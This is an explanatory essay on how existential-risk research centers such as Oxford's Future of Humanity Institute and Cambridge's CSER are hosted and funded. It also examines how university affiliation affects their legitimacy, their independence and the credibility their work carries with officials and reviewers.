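# Universities as Hosts for Existential-Risk Research Centers: Legitimacy and Independence

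## The centers and the ways they can be hosted

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Since 2005 a handful of research centers have studied such risks, including engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. They try to work out how likely particular catastrophes are and what governments or companies could do about them. They also work hard to persuade other academics that the subject deserves study. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds such research, describes a year of one center's work in a grant notice, *University of Cambridge* (2023). In 2022 the Cambridge center it supported produced 24 publications, including papers on catastrophic warming and huge volcanic eruptions, ran a conference, and advised the United Nations and several governments.

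Some of these centers are parts of universities and others are separate organizations. A founder or funder has to choose one of these arrangements or something in between, and a university officer has to decide whether to host a center. Oxford once had two such centers, but both have closed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

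The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. It has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023, according to CSER's *About us* page. CSER is still open, and the political scientist S. M. Amadae has been its director since March 2025, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae* page.

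The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) operated at Oxford from 2018 until it closed at the end of July 2025. It studied how to do the most good, with existential risk as one part of that subject. Hilary Greaves was the founding director, according to *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* by Vivalt, a later director.

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI in 2018. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021, and Ben Garfinkel now leads it.

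### Why the work is hard to place

Universities sort researchers by discipline, and existential risk doesn't belong to any one discipline. FHI brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together inside a faculty of philosophy. When CSER sought an assistant professor for 2026, the University of Cambridge asked for a doctorate "in a relevant field" in its notice, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. The likely areas it listed were future technology, the breakdown of global systems, disaster management and international security. A conventional department would struggle to decide who should sit on the hiring panel for such a post.

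The methods are unsettled too, since nobody can observe repeated human extinctions and count them. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's own researchers, gives an example from his work with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand on whether particle accelerators could destroy the planet. Suppose a physicist calculates that the chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a mistake. The result is then little comfort, because most of the remaining risk may lie in the cases where the calculation is wrong, and it gives no estimate for those. Referees from physics and philosophy would probably judge that argument by different standards.

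Money follows the same lines. Academic funders, Sandberg writes, prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. By his figures, 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, a cross-disciplinary part of the university through which the donor James Martin provided the first money. The reinsurance company Amlin supplied 20% and private donors the other 20%. (The split seems to leave out a European Union project on human enhancement that FHI worked on from 2006 to 2008.)

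Existential-risk centers have relied on gifts far more than university research as a whole does. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), the English regulator's yearly account of what university activities earn and cost, puts research income in England and Northern Ireland at £10.9 billion. The research councils, public bodies that award grants by competition, paid £2.5 billion of that, while new donations came to £142 million. Existential-risk centers can also win public money. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) notice advertises a CSER post on a program funded by UK Research and Innovation, the body that oversees the research councils.

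### Four hosting models

A hosting model is the legal and administrative arrangement under which a center employs people, holds money and uses a name.

A **faculty institute** is part of one academic department or faculty, which controls its appointments and accounts. FHI was one. An **interdisciplinary umbrella** is a university unit that houses several centers and belongs to no single discipline. CSER has been part of one since 2023, and the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) advertisement describes a unit with three centers and spending of about £6 million a year.

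A **university center with a companion charity** has a separate charity that raises money, hires or buys services on its behalf. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended two grants totaling £2,395,000 for GPI's operating costs, to go through both Oxford and a charity named the Effective Ventures Foundation. An **independent nonprofit**, such as GovAI since 2021, is its own legal entity, with its own board, payroll and accounts.

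| Hosting model | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who can close the center | Whose name is on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty institute | The university, through the faculty | The university, in the faculty's accounts | The university, or the faculty by letting contracts lapse | The center's and the university's |
| Interdisciplinary umbrella | The university, through the umbrella | The university, in the umbrella's accounts | The university | The center's and the university's |
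| University center with a companion charity | The university employs the researchers; the charity may employ support staff | The university and the charity, each its own share | The university; the charity's trustees can withdraw their help | The center's and the university's |
| Independent nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Its board | The nonprofit's alone |

A university employs the researchers under every model except the independent nonprofit, but the office that makes the decisions varies. An umbrella institute frees a center from a single discipline, but the institute still reports to someone higher in the university. Cambridge's sits in the School of Arts and Humanities, as the University of Cambridge said when it launched the institute. Universities also close umbrella institutes. In February 2026, University College London announced that it would disband its interdisciplinary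 Institute of Advanced Studies that July because the institute was not financially sustainable, as Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reported.

Real centers also mix these types. FHI got most of its early money from the Martin School and for years shared offices with another Oxford ethics center. But the Faculty of Philosophy, which held FHI's accounts and contracts, had the final authority. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. A university spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times attributed the closure to a regular review of research structures.

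### Inside a university center

Legally, a center is usually part of its university, though its director, website and logo make it look like a separate organization. It cannot employ anyone, sign a contract or open a bank account itself, so it relies on a legal entity, such as the university, to do these things.

Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, found that 94% of British academics who both teach and do research were on open-ended contracts in 2024–25, while 64% of research-only staff were on fixed terms. Fixed-term contracts tend to end when the grant funding them does. A center funded by gifts and grants employs mainly research-only staff, and short-term funding can affect its senior posts too. An assistant professorship at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was funded for three years "in the first instance". CSER's notice for a new director,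 *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered a one-year post and made the case for a permanent one conditional on the success of a new master's degree.

A head of department or the chair of a faculty board ranks above the center's director. According to *Responsibilities of Heads of Department*, a 2023 document from one of the University of Oxford's science divisions, the head signs letters of appointment for research staff, approves applications for research funding, prepares the budget, allocates rooms and takes a leading role with donors. The head can also dismiss researchers during probation. Under Oxford's *Council Regulations 3 of 2004*, which also cover the humanities, almost all employees need permission from the head of department, the faculty board chair or the head of division to hold a second appointment, such as a paid day a week at a companion charity.

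A center's director may have the idea for a new post and raise all the money for it, but still be unable to complete the hire alone. Suppose the director wants to hire a biologist and finds a funder. The head of department approves the application, the funder pays the university, finance staff open an account, a panel interviews the candidates, and the head signs the offer letter.

Centers are funded mostly through gifts and grants, which differ in how much control the funder has over the money. Under the University of Oxford's *Donations* guidance, a gift belongs wholly to the university once it arrives, and the donor may keep no control over it, explicit or implicit. A grant pays for a specific study under constraints that the sponsor sets. As an example for its departments, the University of Cambridge classifies money to examine how shark migration relates to global warming as a grant,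 and money for "the research and other activities of Professor Plum" as a donation.

Donors can still restrict a gift to a purpose they name in writing, and the university may then spend it only on that purpose. At Oxford, a gift to a sub-unit of a department, such as a faculty institute, normally counts as restricted unless it is under £10,000 or the department can spend it within the financial year. The cash goes to a central Gift Registry with its own bank account, according to accounting notes from the University of Oxford. When a donor pays for an academic post, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Donor Charter* (2024) reserves the search and selection for the university. A donor can therefore be fairly sure that the money will support existential-risk research, but can't ensure that a particular person gets the job or that the center spends the money soon.

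Hosts also charge overhead, the share of a grant that they keep for buildings and administration. British universities calculate a project's full economic cost by adding a share of the cost of premises and central offices, plus a margin for future investment, to its direct costs. Research councils typically pay 80% of that figure, but *Understanding low levels of FEC cost recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) reports that universities recover only about 70% on average. The Office for Students puts the recovery for 2024–25 at 69.8% on research-council work and 55.8% on work for UK charities. At the average rate for charity work, a university must find about £440,000 towards a project with a full cost of £1 million. The total shortfall on research in England and Northern Ireland was £5.5 billion. The largest surplus, £3.6 billion, came from teaching that the state does not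 fund, mostly of overseas students.

These figures are averages, and a generous gift can cover its own overhead. Still, they help explain how a center can look rich from outside but expensive to the faculty that houses it. If the gift pays only for researchers, the host must cover their rooms, payroll administration and other paperwork with income from other people's teaching. A center with its own degree course can answer that complaint, which is probably one reason CSER's future directorship depended on a master's program.

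### Legitimacy and independence

A center has legitimacy when people who have not read its work believe it. A minister's adviser who receives a report on engineered pandemics will seldom check the models, but will look at who wrote it and where they work. These credentials matter more in a field that many people find odd than they would in chemistry. CSER's founders openly sought legitimacy from Cambridge, setting out to draw on its intellectual resources and on "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence". Bostrom made the same point about Oxford in a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, in which "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". Legitimacy does not guarantee quality, because a weak paper from a famous university may get read when a strong one from an unknown nonprofit does not.

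A center's independence has three parts. The first is the freedom to choose its research questions. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years, researchers felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognize, and sometimes had to take on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The second is the ability to hire, spend and sign contracts without outside permission. Sandberg says that GovAI left Oxford to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. The third is having more than one funder, so that the center can survive if any single donor withdraws.

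A center can gain one kind of independence and lose another. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Sandberg credits the foundation's unrestricted money with freeing FHI to pursue what it thought mattered most. But the grant made Open Philanthropy FHI's most important funder, and the faculty still controlled hiring. CSER has also depended on a single donor, though on a smaller scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant notice, CSER could not have recruited the director who started in July 2023 without the institute's support. A nonprofit with its own board and payroll can be just as dependent on one donor.

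## What a university provides and how much its name is worth

A university gives a center services as well as a name, and a founder can get some of those services elsewhere. Libraries are probably the easiest to replace, since a nonprofit can pay for subscriptions and much of the work in this field is free online. Degrees are the hardest, because an ordinary nonprofit can't award them. FHI started two schemes for younger researchers in 2018. One paid people to work at the institute for two years, which a nonprofit could also do. The other paid for doctorates at Oxford, and Sandberg recalls students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. This gave FHI regular contact with people whom a philosophy faculty would not have hired. CSER's planned master's degree also needs a university to award it.

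A university also provides an audience. Demis Hassabis came to an FHI conference in 2011, when his company DeepMind was new, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main address at another in 2013. Speakers like these might have gone to an independent institute too, but Oxford already had philosophers and computer scientists nearby who could attend.

Visas and public grants matter more to a center's daily work. A British employer needs a government license to sponsor most foreign workers. Universities already have one, along with staff who know the rules, while a new nonprofit has to apply. A former FHI manager remembers an Oxford administrator working on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

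UK Research and Innovation routinely accepts applications from universities, but most independent nonprofits must first prove that they have enough research capacity of their own. FHI won a €2 million European Research Council grant through Oxford to study how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty.

Some universities also help their researchers meet officials. The Oxford Martin School pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and paid for policy work abroad when they had a good answer. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy puts academics in touch with civil servants. Its directory page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, lists 19 people connected with CSER. An independent group would have to build such contacts one at a time.

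### Testing the name on civil servants

The value of the name itself is harder to determine because good researchers tend to gather at famous universities. An adviser who trusts a report from Oxford may be responding to the university's reputation or to the quality of the report. Experimenters can separate the two by giving people the same text under different names.

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, tested how the source of a text affects its credibility with policy analysts in the government of British Columbia. The analysts read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax rule that lets couples share income to reduce their tax. Half of them saw the true source of each text. For the other half, Doberstein switched the sources at random between academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. The analysts rated each text on a four-step scale from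 "not credible at all" to "very credible".

In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein reports how analysts' ratings of texts changed with the named author. The Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, wrote one of the minimum-wage texts, and under its own name the text got the lowest average rating of its group. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%, to almost four times what they had been. If a third of readers would have found the text credible under the think tank's name, about two-thirds would have done so under the university's. When Doberstein credited a text by Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

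Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern there, and Doberstein's conference abstract, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), gives a total of 701 analysts across the four provinces. That is a decent sample of the relevant readers, but the replication was not independent.

The effects would probably be smaller for existential-risk centers. Both think tanks have well-known politics, and in the repeat study, analysts gave much less credit to sources they saw as ideological, so part of the gap comes from distrust of partisans. A nonprofit that models pandemics has no obvious political side and might lose less credibility. But one that also campaigns for AI laws could look like an advocacy group, and analysts ranked those below think tanks. The analysts were also rating short summaries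 on familiar subjects, and a high rating does not mean they would have acted on the research.

Doberstein had reservations about civil servants' preference for academics, worrying in UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) that many of them were taking shortcuts and "in essence giving academics a free pass".

### Testing the name on expert reviewers

The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested whether a famous name influences even experts, who can judge a paper for themselves. They took twelve published papers, replaced the authors with invented people at invented institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had printed them. Editors and reviewers recognized three of the papers. The other nine went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them.

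Peters and Ceci's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. Reviewers disagree so often that some of the papers might have been rejected anyway.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes that study and reports a better-controlled one, run at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121, and only one group could see the authors' names and institutions. Almost all of the 500 papers got two reviewers from each group. The researchers used the scores from reviewers who could not see names as a measure of each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers favored certain authors more than that quality would explain.

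A paper with an author from one of the world's top 50 computer science universities had 1.58 times the odds of a favorable score, which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%. The odds were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author and 2.10 times as high for one with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

Tomkins and colleagues also compared papers written mostly by academics with papers from companies, governments, nonprofits and people with no affiliation. The multiplier for academic papers was 1.07, which could easily be chance. They hardly discuss this figure, but it may be the most useful one for a founder. Reviewers favored prestigious institutions but did not clearly favor universities. An unknown university might therefore add little to a center's reputation, and a well-regarded nonprofit might not need a university affiliation.

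The experiment has weaknesses. Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names tended to choose papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in how much they liked the papers' subjects. The experiment also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers and the organizers chose among them. A more serious objection, from *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), is that the statistical test Tomkins and colleagues used can, in some circumstances, indicate bias at least half the time when none exists.

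An earlier experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank also gave a different result. She randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who either were or were not told who wrote them. Hiding this information made little difference for authors at the top and bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compares scores for 5,027 papers and finds that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change. Other things may also have changed at the same time.

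In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 papers submitted to the same conference from 2019 to 2025, when its rules hid authors' names. The papers all had scores near the cutoff, where a senior reviewer decides. Among papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted slightly less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors had already posted the paper online, where anyone could see who wrote it, and 0.2 points otherwise.

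Ibrahim and colleagues then checked how the papers fared later. If the senior reviewers had held lesser-known institutions to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those places should have turned out better than the others, but there was no sign of that. Senior reviewers may have been using the institution as a fairly accurate clue to quality. Existential-risk centers often post papers before review, so their affiliations are usually visible. But an effect of 3.4 points is small compared with the differences Doberstein found among civil servants, who had less expertise to rely on.

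AI reviewers show a similar preference. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, assess ten papers under many combinations of invented authors and real universities. The model gave lower quality scores in every field when the author was at Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, instead of Harvard or Stanford. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly too weak to rely on. All four are universities, so this is again evidence about rank.

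### Whom the public trusts on AI

Public opinion matters to a center less directly, but politicians have some reason to listen to people whom voters trust. In an early study, FHI researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about who should develop AI. According to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), university researchers and the US military ranked highest, each trusted by about half the public. Technology companies and nonprofits were only slightly behind.

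More recent polls also put universities near the top, though the level of trust is not impressive. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers were among the most trusted sources, along with international bodies and AI researchers at nonprofits. One in five people trusted nobody. The results were published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* gives a combined figure of 69% for AI researchers and international bodies. That figure doesn't separate university researchers from nonprofit ones, so it can't show how much the university label adds.

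In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Slightly more people distrusted schools and universities than trusted them, for a net score of −3, compared with −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. The question grouped schools with universities and was about using AI, so it is only a rough guide to what people think of university research on AI risk.

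People may care more about independence and expertise than about university affiliation. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), 56% of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to govern AI, while 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Researchers at a nonprofit could fit that description as well as professors could.

These polls are all American, and their results may not hold elsewhere. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately because attitudes to AI differed so much between the two groups.

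### Parliament and the United Nations

FHI had a strong record with governments for a small institute. The UK Parliament invited at least eight FHI researchers to present, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations on 7 October 2015 about AI and international security. Ord later advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and a British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly.

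It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller the year before his UN appearance, and he might well have been invited if he had worked elsewhere. Ord also had a widely read book. Oxford's name probably did more for people who were not yet famous. Several junior FHI researchers took temporary postings in government departments, and an official considering an unknown 26-year-old has little to go on except a CV with Oxford on it.

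Independent groups now get similar invitations. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, its list of participants included Oxford and Stanford as well as three groups that didn't belong to a university: GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute. The government wanted people who understood advanced AI, and by then many of them worked at nonprofits.

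But some of these people had made their reputations at universities first. GovAI had spent its early years inside FHI. In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's readiness for extreme risks, and a minister mentioned it favorably in a speech. FHI had helped to write the report, and readers could see that its authors included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge.

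A university's name probably matters most when both the subject and the speaker are unfamiliar. In 2005 existential risk was an odd thing to study, and few officials would have known whom to ask about it. By 2023, an official could look for people with a record of useful advice. A new center working on a risk that officials already take seriously may therefore need a university less than FHI did, as long as it can hire people those officials already know. A center with unknown staff and a strange subject would still have good reason to want one.

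### Whether FHI repaid Oxford

FHI gained prestige from Oxford, but some of its admirers argue that it later gave Oxford more prestige than it had received. On this view, Oxford took a risk on a strange subject and became known as one of the places where serious work on AI risk began. Sandberg points out that several of FHI's topics were derided at first and became respectable later. If this view is right, the benefits of hosting an unusual center take a long time to appear, and closing the center early is a mistake even by the university's own standards.

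Skeptics reply that a few famous papers and books do not impress a philosophy faculty. Much of Bostrom's fame outside universities rests on a small part of his work, and influence over technology executives does not necessarily earn him respect among philosophers. By its own count, FHI produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. But many of its publications were about technology, forecasting or risk, and would have done little for the reputation of a faculty that wanted to be known for logic or ethics.

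Attention could also be embarrassing. Sandberg collected some of the tabloid headlines FHI inspired, including one in which an "Oxford boffin" warned of human extinction and another about hibernating robot aliens. Readers of those stories would have remembered Oxford more easily than FHI.

Both sides have a point, because Oxford as a whole gained most of the public credit while the Faculty of Philosophy processed the contracts and answered the emails. The credit also came slowly. A faculty board that has to find rooms and administrators this year may not care much about a reputation that the university will enjoy in 20 years. Fame may therefore do little to protect a center if the people who can close it are not the ones who benefit from that fame.

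### When the host is in trouble

A center also shares its university's political and financial problems. In April 2025 the US government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university refused its demands about admissions, hiring and governance. A federal judge ruled that September that the government had acted illegally. Columbia University settled in July 2025. It agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million over claims of discrimination against Jewish employees, and the government restored most of the $400 million in grants it had canceled. Northwestern University agreed to pay $75 million that November.

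A center inside one of these universities could not have stayed out of these disputes, even though they had nothing to do with existential risk. Its federal grants belong to the university, so it can't negotiate a separate settlement. Private gifts offer some protection, but not much if the university responds to its losses by stopping all hiring, as Harvard did in March 2025.

British universities have less dramatic problems, but they can do similar damage. In January 2025, Cardiff University proposed cutting 400 academic jobs. Since overseas students' fees subsidize research, a fall in overseas recruitment can put pressure on a center even if it does no teaching. University College London's decision to disband its Institute of Advanced Studies shows the risk to centers in interdisciplinary units, which have no large undergraduate course to help justify keeping them. A university's finance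 office may be looking for things to close even while the university's name still impresses ministers' advisers.

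## Choosing a place inside the university: the Cambridge case

A founder who still wants a university host after weighing these risks must choose where in the university to put the center. Most centers join either a single faculty or an interdisciplinary umbrella body, and the choice affects whom they can hire and for how long.

A faculty judges work by the standards of its own discipline. Suppose an institute in a philosophy faculty wants to hire a volcanologist because a huge eruption could cause global famine. Most of the hiring panel will be philosophers, who may not know which geology journals are selective and will probably wonder what a volcanologist could teach their students. They would find an ethicist's publications and teaching much easier to assess. The institute can therefore end up with more philosophers than its research needs, even if everyone on the panel wants it to succeed.

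In return, a faculty can offer permanence through its undergraduates, permanent lectureships and established subject. Some interdisciplinary institutes seek these by becoming departments. In December 2024, the board that oversees Cambridge's academic work proposed replacing the Bennett Institute of Public Policy with a department inside the Faculty of Human, Social and Political Science. According to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (2024), the department would keep the institute's focus on practitioners and expand some of its work. A center for existential risk would find it harder to make the same case, since public policy already has degrees and professors at many universities.

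An umbrella can put a volcanologist, a philosopher and a computer scientist on the same hiring panel, and it doesn't need the person it hires to teach a particular undergraduate course. But it often has no permanent posts. In 2025 CSER advertised on the job site Bright Network for a research assistant to work with its director on subjects such as nuclear war and AI. The job was three days a week for 12 months "in the first instance". People on such contracts spend part of their time looking for the next one. An umbrella's managers also have to justify its existence whenever the university reorganizes, which Oxford's philosophers seldom have to do for their subject.

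### A sponsor without authority

A center can also receive money from an umbrella organization while being housed elsewhere. The Oxford Martin School supported FHI in this way from 2005 to 2015, according to the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

The arrangement suited a new institute. The School wanted interdisciplinary research that might change the world, so FHI did not have to persuade philosophers to pay for work on nanotechnology. The faculty also benefited, because it gained an institute that others largely funded.

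A sponsor who values the work may have no power to keep it going. After its funding ended in 2015, the School still worked with many FHI researchers on policy and public events. Its director, Charles Godfray, welcomed Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift and called FHI "a world-renowned centre of deep thinking". But he could not renew a contract in the Faculty of Philosophy.

The size of the gift also depended on the faculty. The £13.3 million was a maximum. Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures committed £6 million at the start and earmarked further money for recruiting staff. A center that can't hire may therefore be unable to collect all the money its donors have offered.

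### How CSER settled in Cambridge

CSER's founders announced it in November 2012, before they had a building or any long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a forum post by CSER's acting manager, describes the next nine months. Price asked FHI to help raise money, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council to fund a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Its leaders included Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability.

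CSER expected to hire a research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to the centre. In the meantime, Tallinn's donation paid for lectures, workshops and grant applications. It also bought part of the acting manager's time from FHI, which used the money to hire part-time help.

Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and provide administrative support. CRASSH is an interdisciplinary unit. Under the university's ordinances, it is run by a management committee and is independent of any faculty or department. CSER therefore never had to fit into a philosophy faculty, although Price held a Cambridge chair in philosophy.

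In 2016 CSER helped launch a second center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the ethics and effects of AI and was planned as a ten-year, £10 million project. On 21 November 2023, Cambridge combined both centers with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems, to form the Institute for Technology and Humanity. In its launch notice, the institute described itself as a "useful umbrella structure" and said the centers would continue working in their own areas.

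CRASSH and the new institute both belong to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, so CSER could move from one to the other without having to convince new senior officials that it belonged in the humanities. This probably made the move easier.

The merger also made CSER part of a larger teaching operation. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the institute's leaders described plans for more master's and doctoral programs. By July 2026 the institute offered degrees in AI ethics, human-inspired AI, and global risk and resilience, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The Global Risk and Resilience master's course took its first students in autumn 2025. Courses like these bring in fees and give a university a reason to keep the staff who teach them.

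### Why the director changed

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's interim director until mid-2023. That May, CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over in July. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $1 million grant to CSER, and its support allowed the center to fund the director's post for five years.

Connelly stayed for 18 months. He left Cambridge in January 2025 after Columbia offered him a job as vice dean for AI initiatives, but he remained on CSER's advisory board, and there is no sign of a quarrel. CSER had begun looking for a successor by November 2024, while he was still director. Candidates could do the one-year job part-time or on loan from another employer. The new director would have to raise money and, in CSER's words, help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

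S. M. Amadae arrived in March 2025 from the University of Helsinki, where she had a tenured post and had directed an international master's program since 2021, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Her experience directing a master's program was useful because the center's chance of a permanent directorship depended on its own master's course. She was still director in May 2026, after her original one-year term had ended, when the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* carried news of an open course on nuclear weapons.

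Connelly and Amadae both came from established positions at other universities. A center without a permanent chair can attract experienced people, but it may struggle to keep them. The Future of Life Institute's grant could pay a director for five years, but another university could still make a better offer.

### What the stability may have cost

CSER is still open, but at 14 years old it is younger than FHI was when Oxford closed it. Some people in the field think it survived by giving up too much.

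Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, is one of the harshest critics of the two Cambridge centers, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. In an online argument after FHI closed, he said FHI had kept its intellectual independence under pressure from its university, while organizations in similar positions had given in and lost their best ideas. He cited the Cambridge centers as examples. He believed they had done more harm than good and wished they didn't exist.

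Habryka had made a more detailed case five years earlier, when he was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. The fund's grant explanations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) included his critique of an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, who then ran CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. They argued that people who study AI's immediate effects and people who study its long-term dangers should pay more attention to each other, because today's technical choices, rules and institutions may last and so affect much more powerful systems later.

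Habryka objected that the article put mass unemployment in the same category as losing control of superhuman AI, which could be far worse. He also criticized the article's suggestion that rules requiring AI to be explainable could direct more money to transparent systems. He argued that nobody had defined "explainable" precisely enough to regulate it, so such rules would be either meaningless or harmful. He feared that tying existential risk to heated debates about jobs would make it harder for people with different politics to cooperate. He thought the article was really an attempt to make peace between two camps.

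These may be good objections to the article, but they are weak evidence about Cambridge. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could have made the same argument at an independent nonprofit because they believed it. Habryka admitted that his critique of one article did not justify his broader view of the centers, and he has since changed his mind about some of it.

The critique also accompanied a $75,080 grant for Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre. Habryka expected her to have "free rein" there and praised both centers for giving some researchers "relatively little institutional oversight". This praise complicates his later argument, because if individual researchers could choose their own topics, the centers had kept at least one important kind of independence.

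Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before becoming CSER's first executive director, denies that the Cambridge centers have been bad for the world but agrees that he had limited control. He was a long way from being a professor, and CSER already had a senior board of professors, most of whom did not work on existential risk and saw the subject differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his stayed out of the center's management.

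By 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh could see that this might limit his influence, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. Ó hÉigeartaigh now thinks that if his main aim had been to pursue his own vision, he should have become a professor first and then started something smaller. He has said that professional obligations limit what he can discuss in public, so his account may be incomplete.

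A center can be independent even if its director is not. If CSER's own board overruled a junior director because its members wanted a broader program, CSER was still making its own decisions. Habryka's charge would be stronger if university officials had blocked research, or if researchers had avoided subjects for fear of them.

The timing gives some support to the less sinister explanation. Dasgupta was already helping to lead the European bid in 2013, before CSER had any postdoctoral researchers, and by 2019 he chaired its management board. The founders had evidently planned from the start to include people who worked on sustainability as well as AI. But they also wanted Cambridge to give their subject "academic respectability", as one of them said in the university's launch announcement. They may have chosen eminent colleagues partly for that reason, and those colleagues brought their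 own interests. The wish to look respectable could then have changed the research without anyone at the university ordering it.

CSER's output doesn't settle the matter either. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) lists papers on whether it is unfair to be born to poor parents and on awarding science grants by lottery, and a report on business school rankings. These seem unlikely to do much to prevent human extinction. But during the same period, CSER researchers helped run a workshop with more than 20 papers on AI safety. They also worked with FHI researchers on advice about AI for a United Nations panel, which highlighted it and four other submissions out of more than 150.

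The Leverhulme Centre also works on a wide range of topics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now works there, warned in a forum comment under the name Sean_o_h that counting all of its roughly 25 staff would exaggerate the number of people working on AI risk. That supports Habryka's complaint that the Cambridge centers are not very focused, but it doesn't show that they wanted to be more focused and that Cambridge prevented it.

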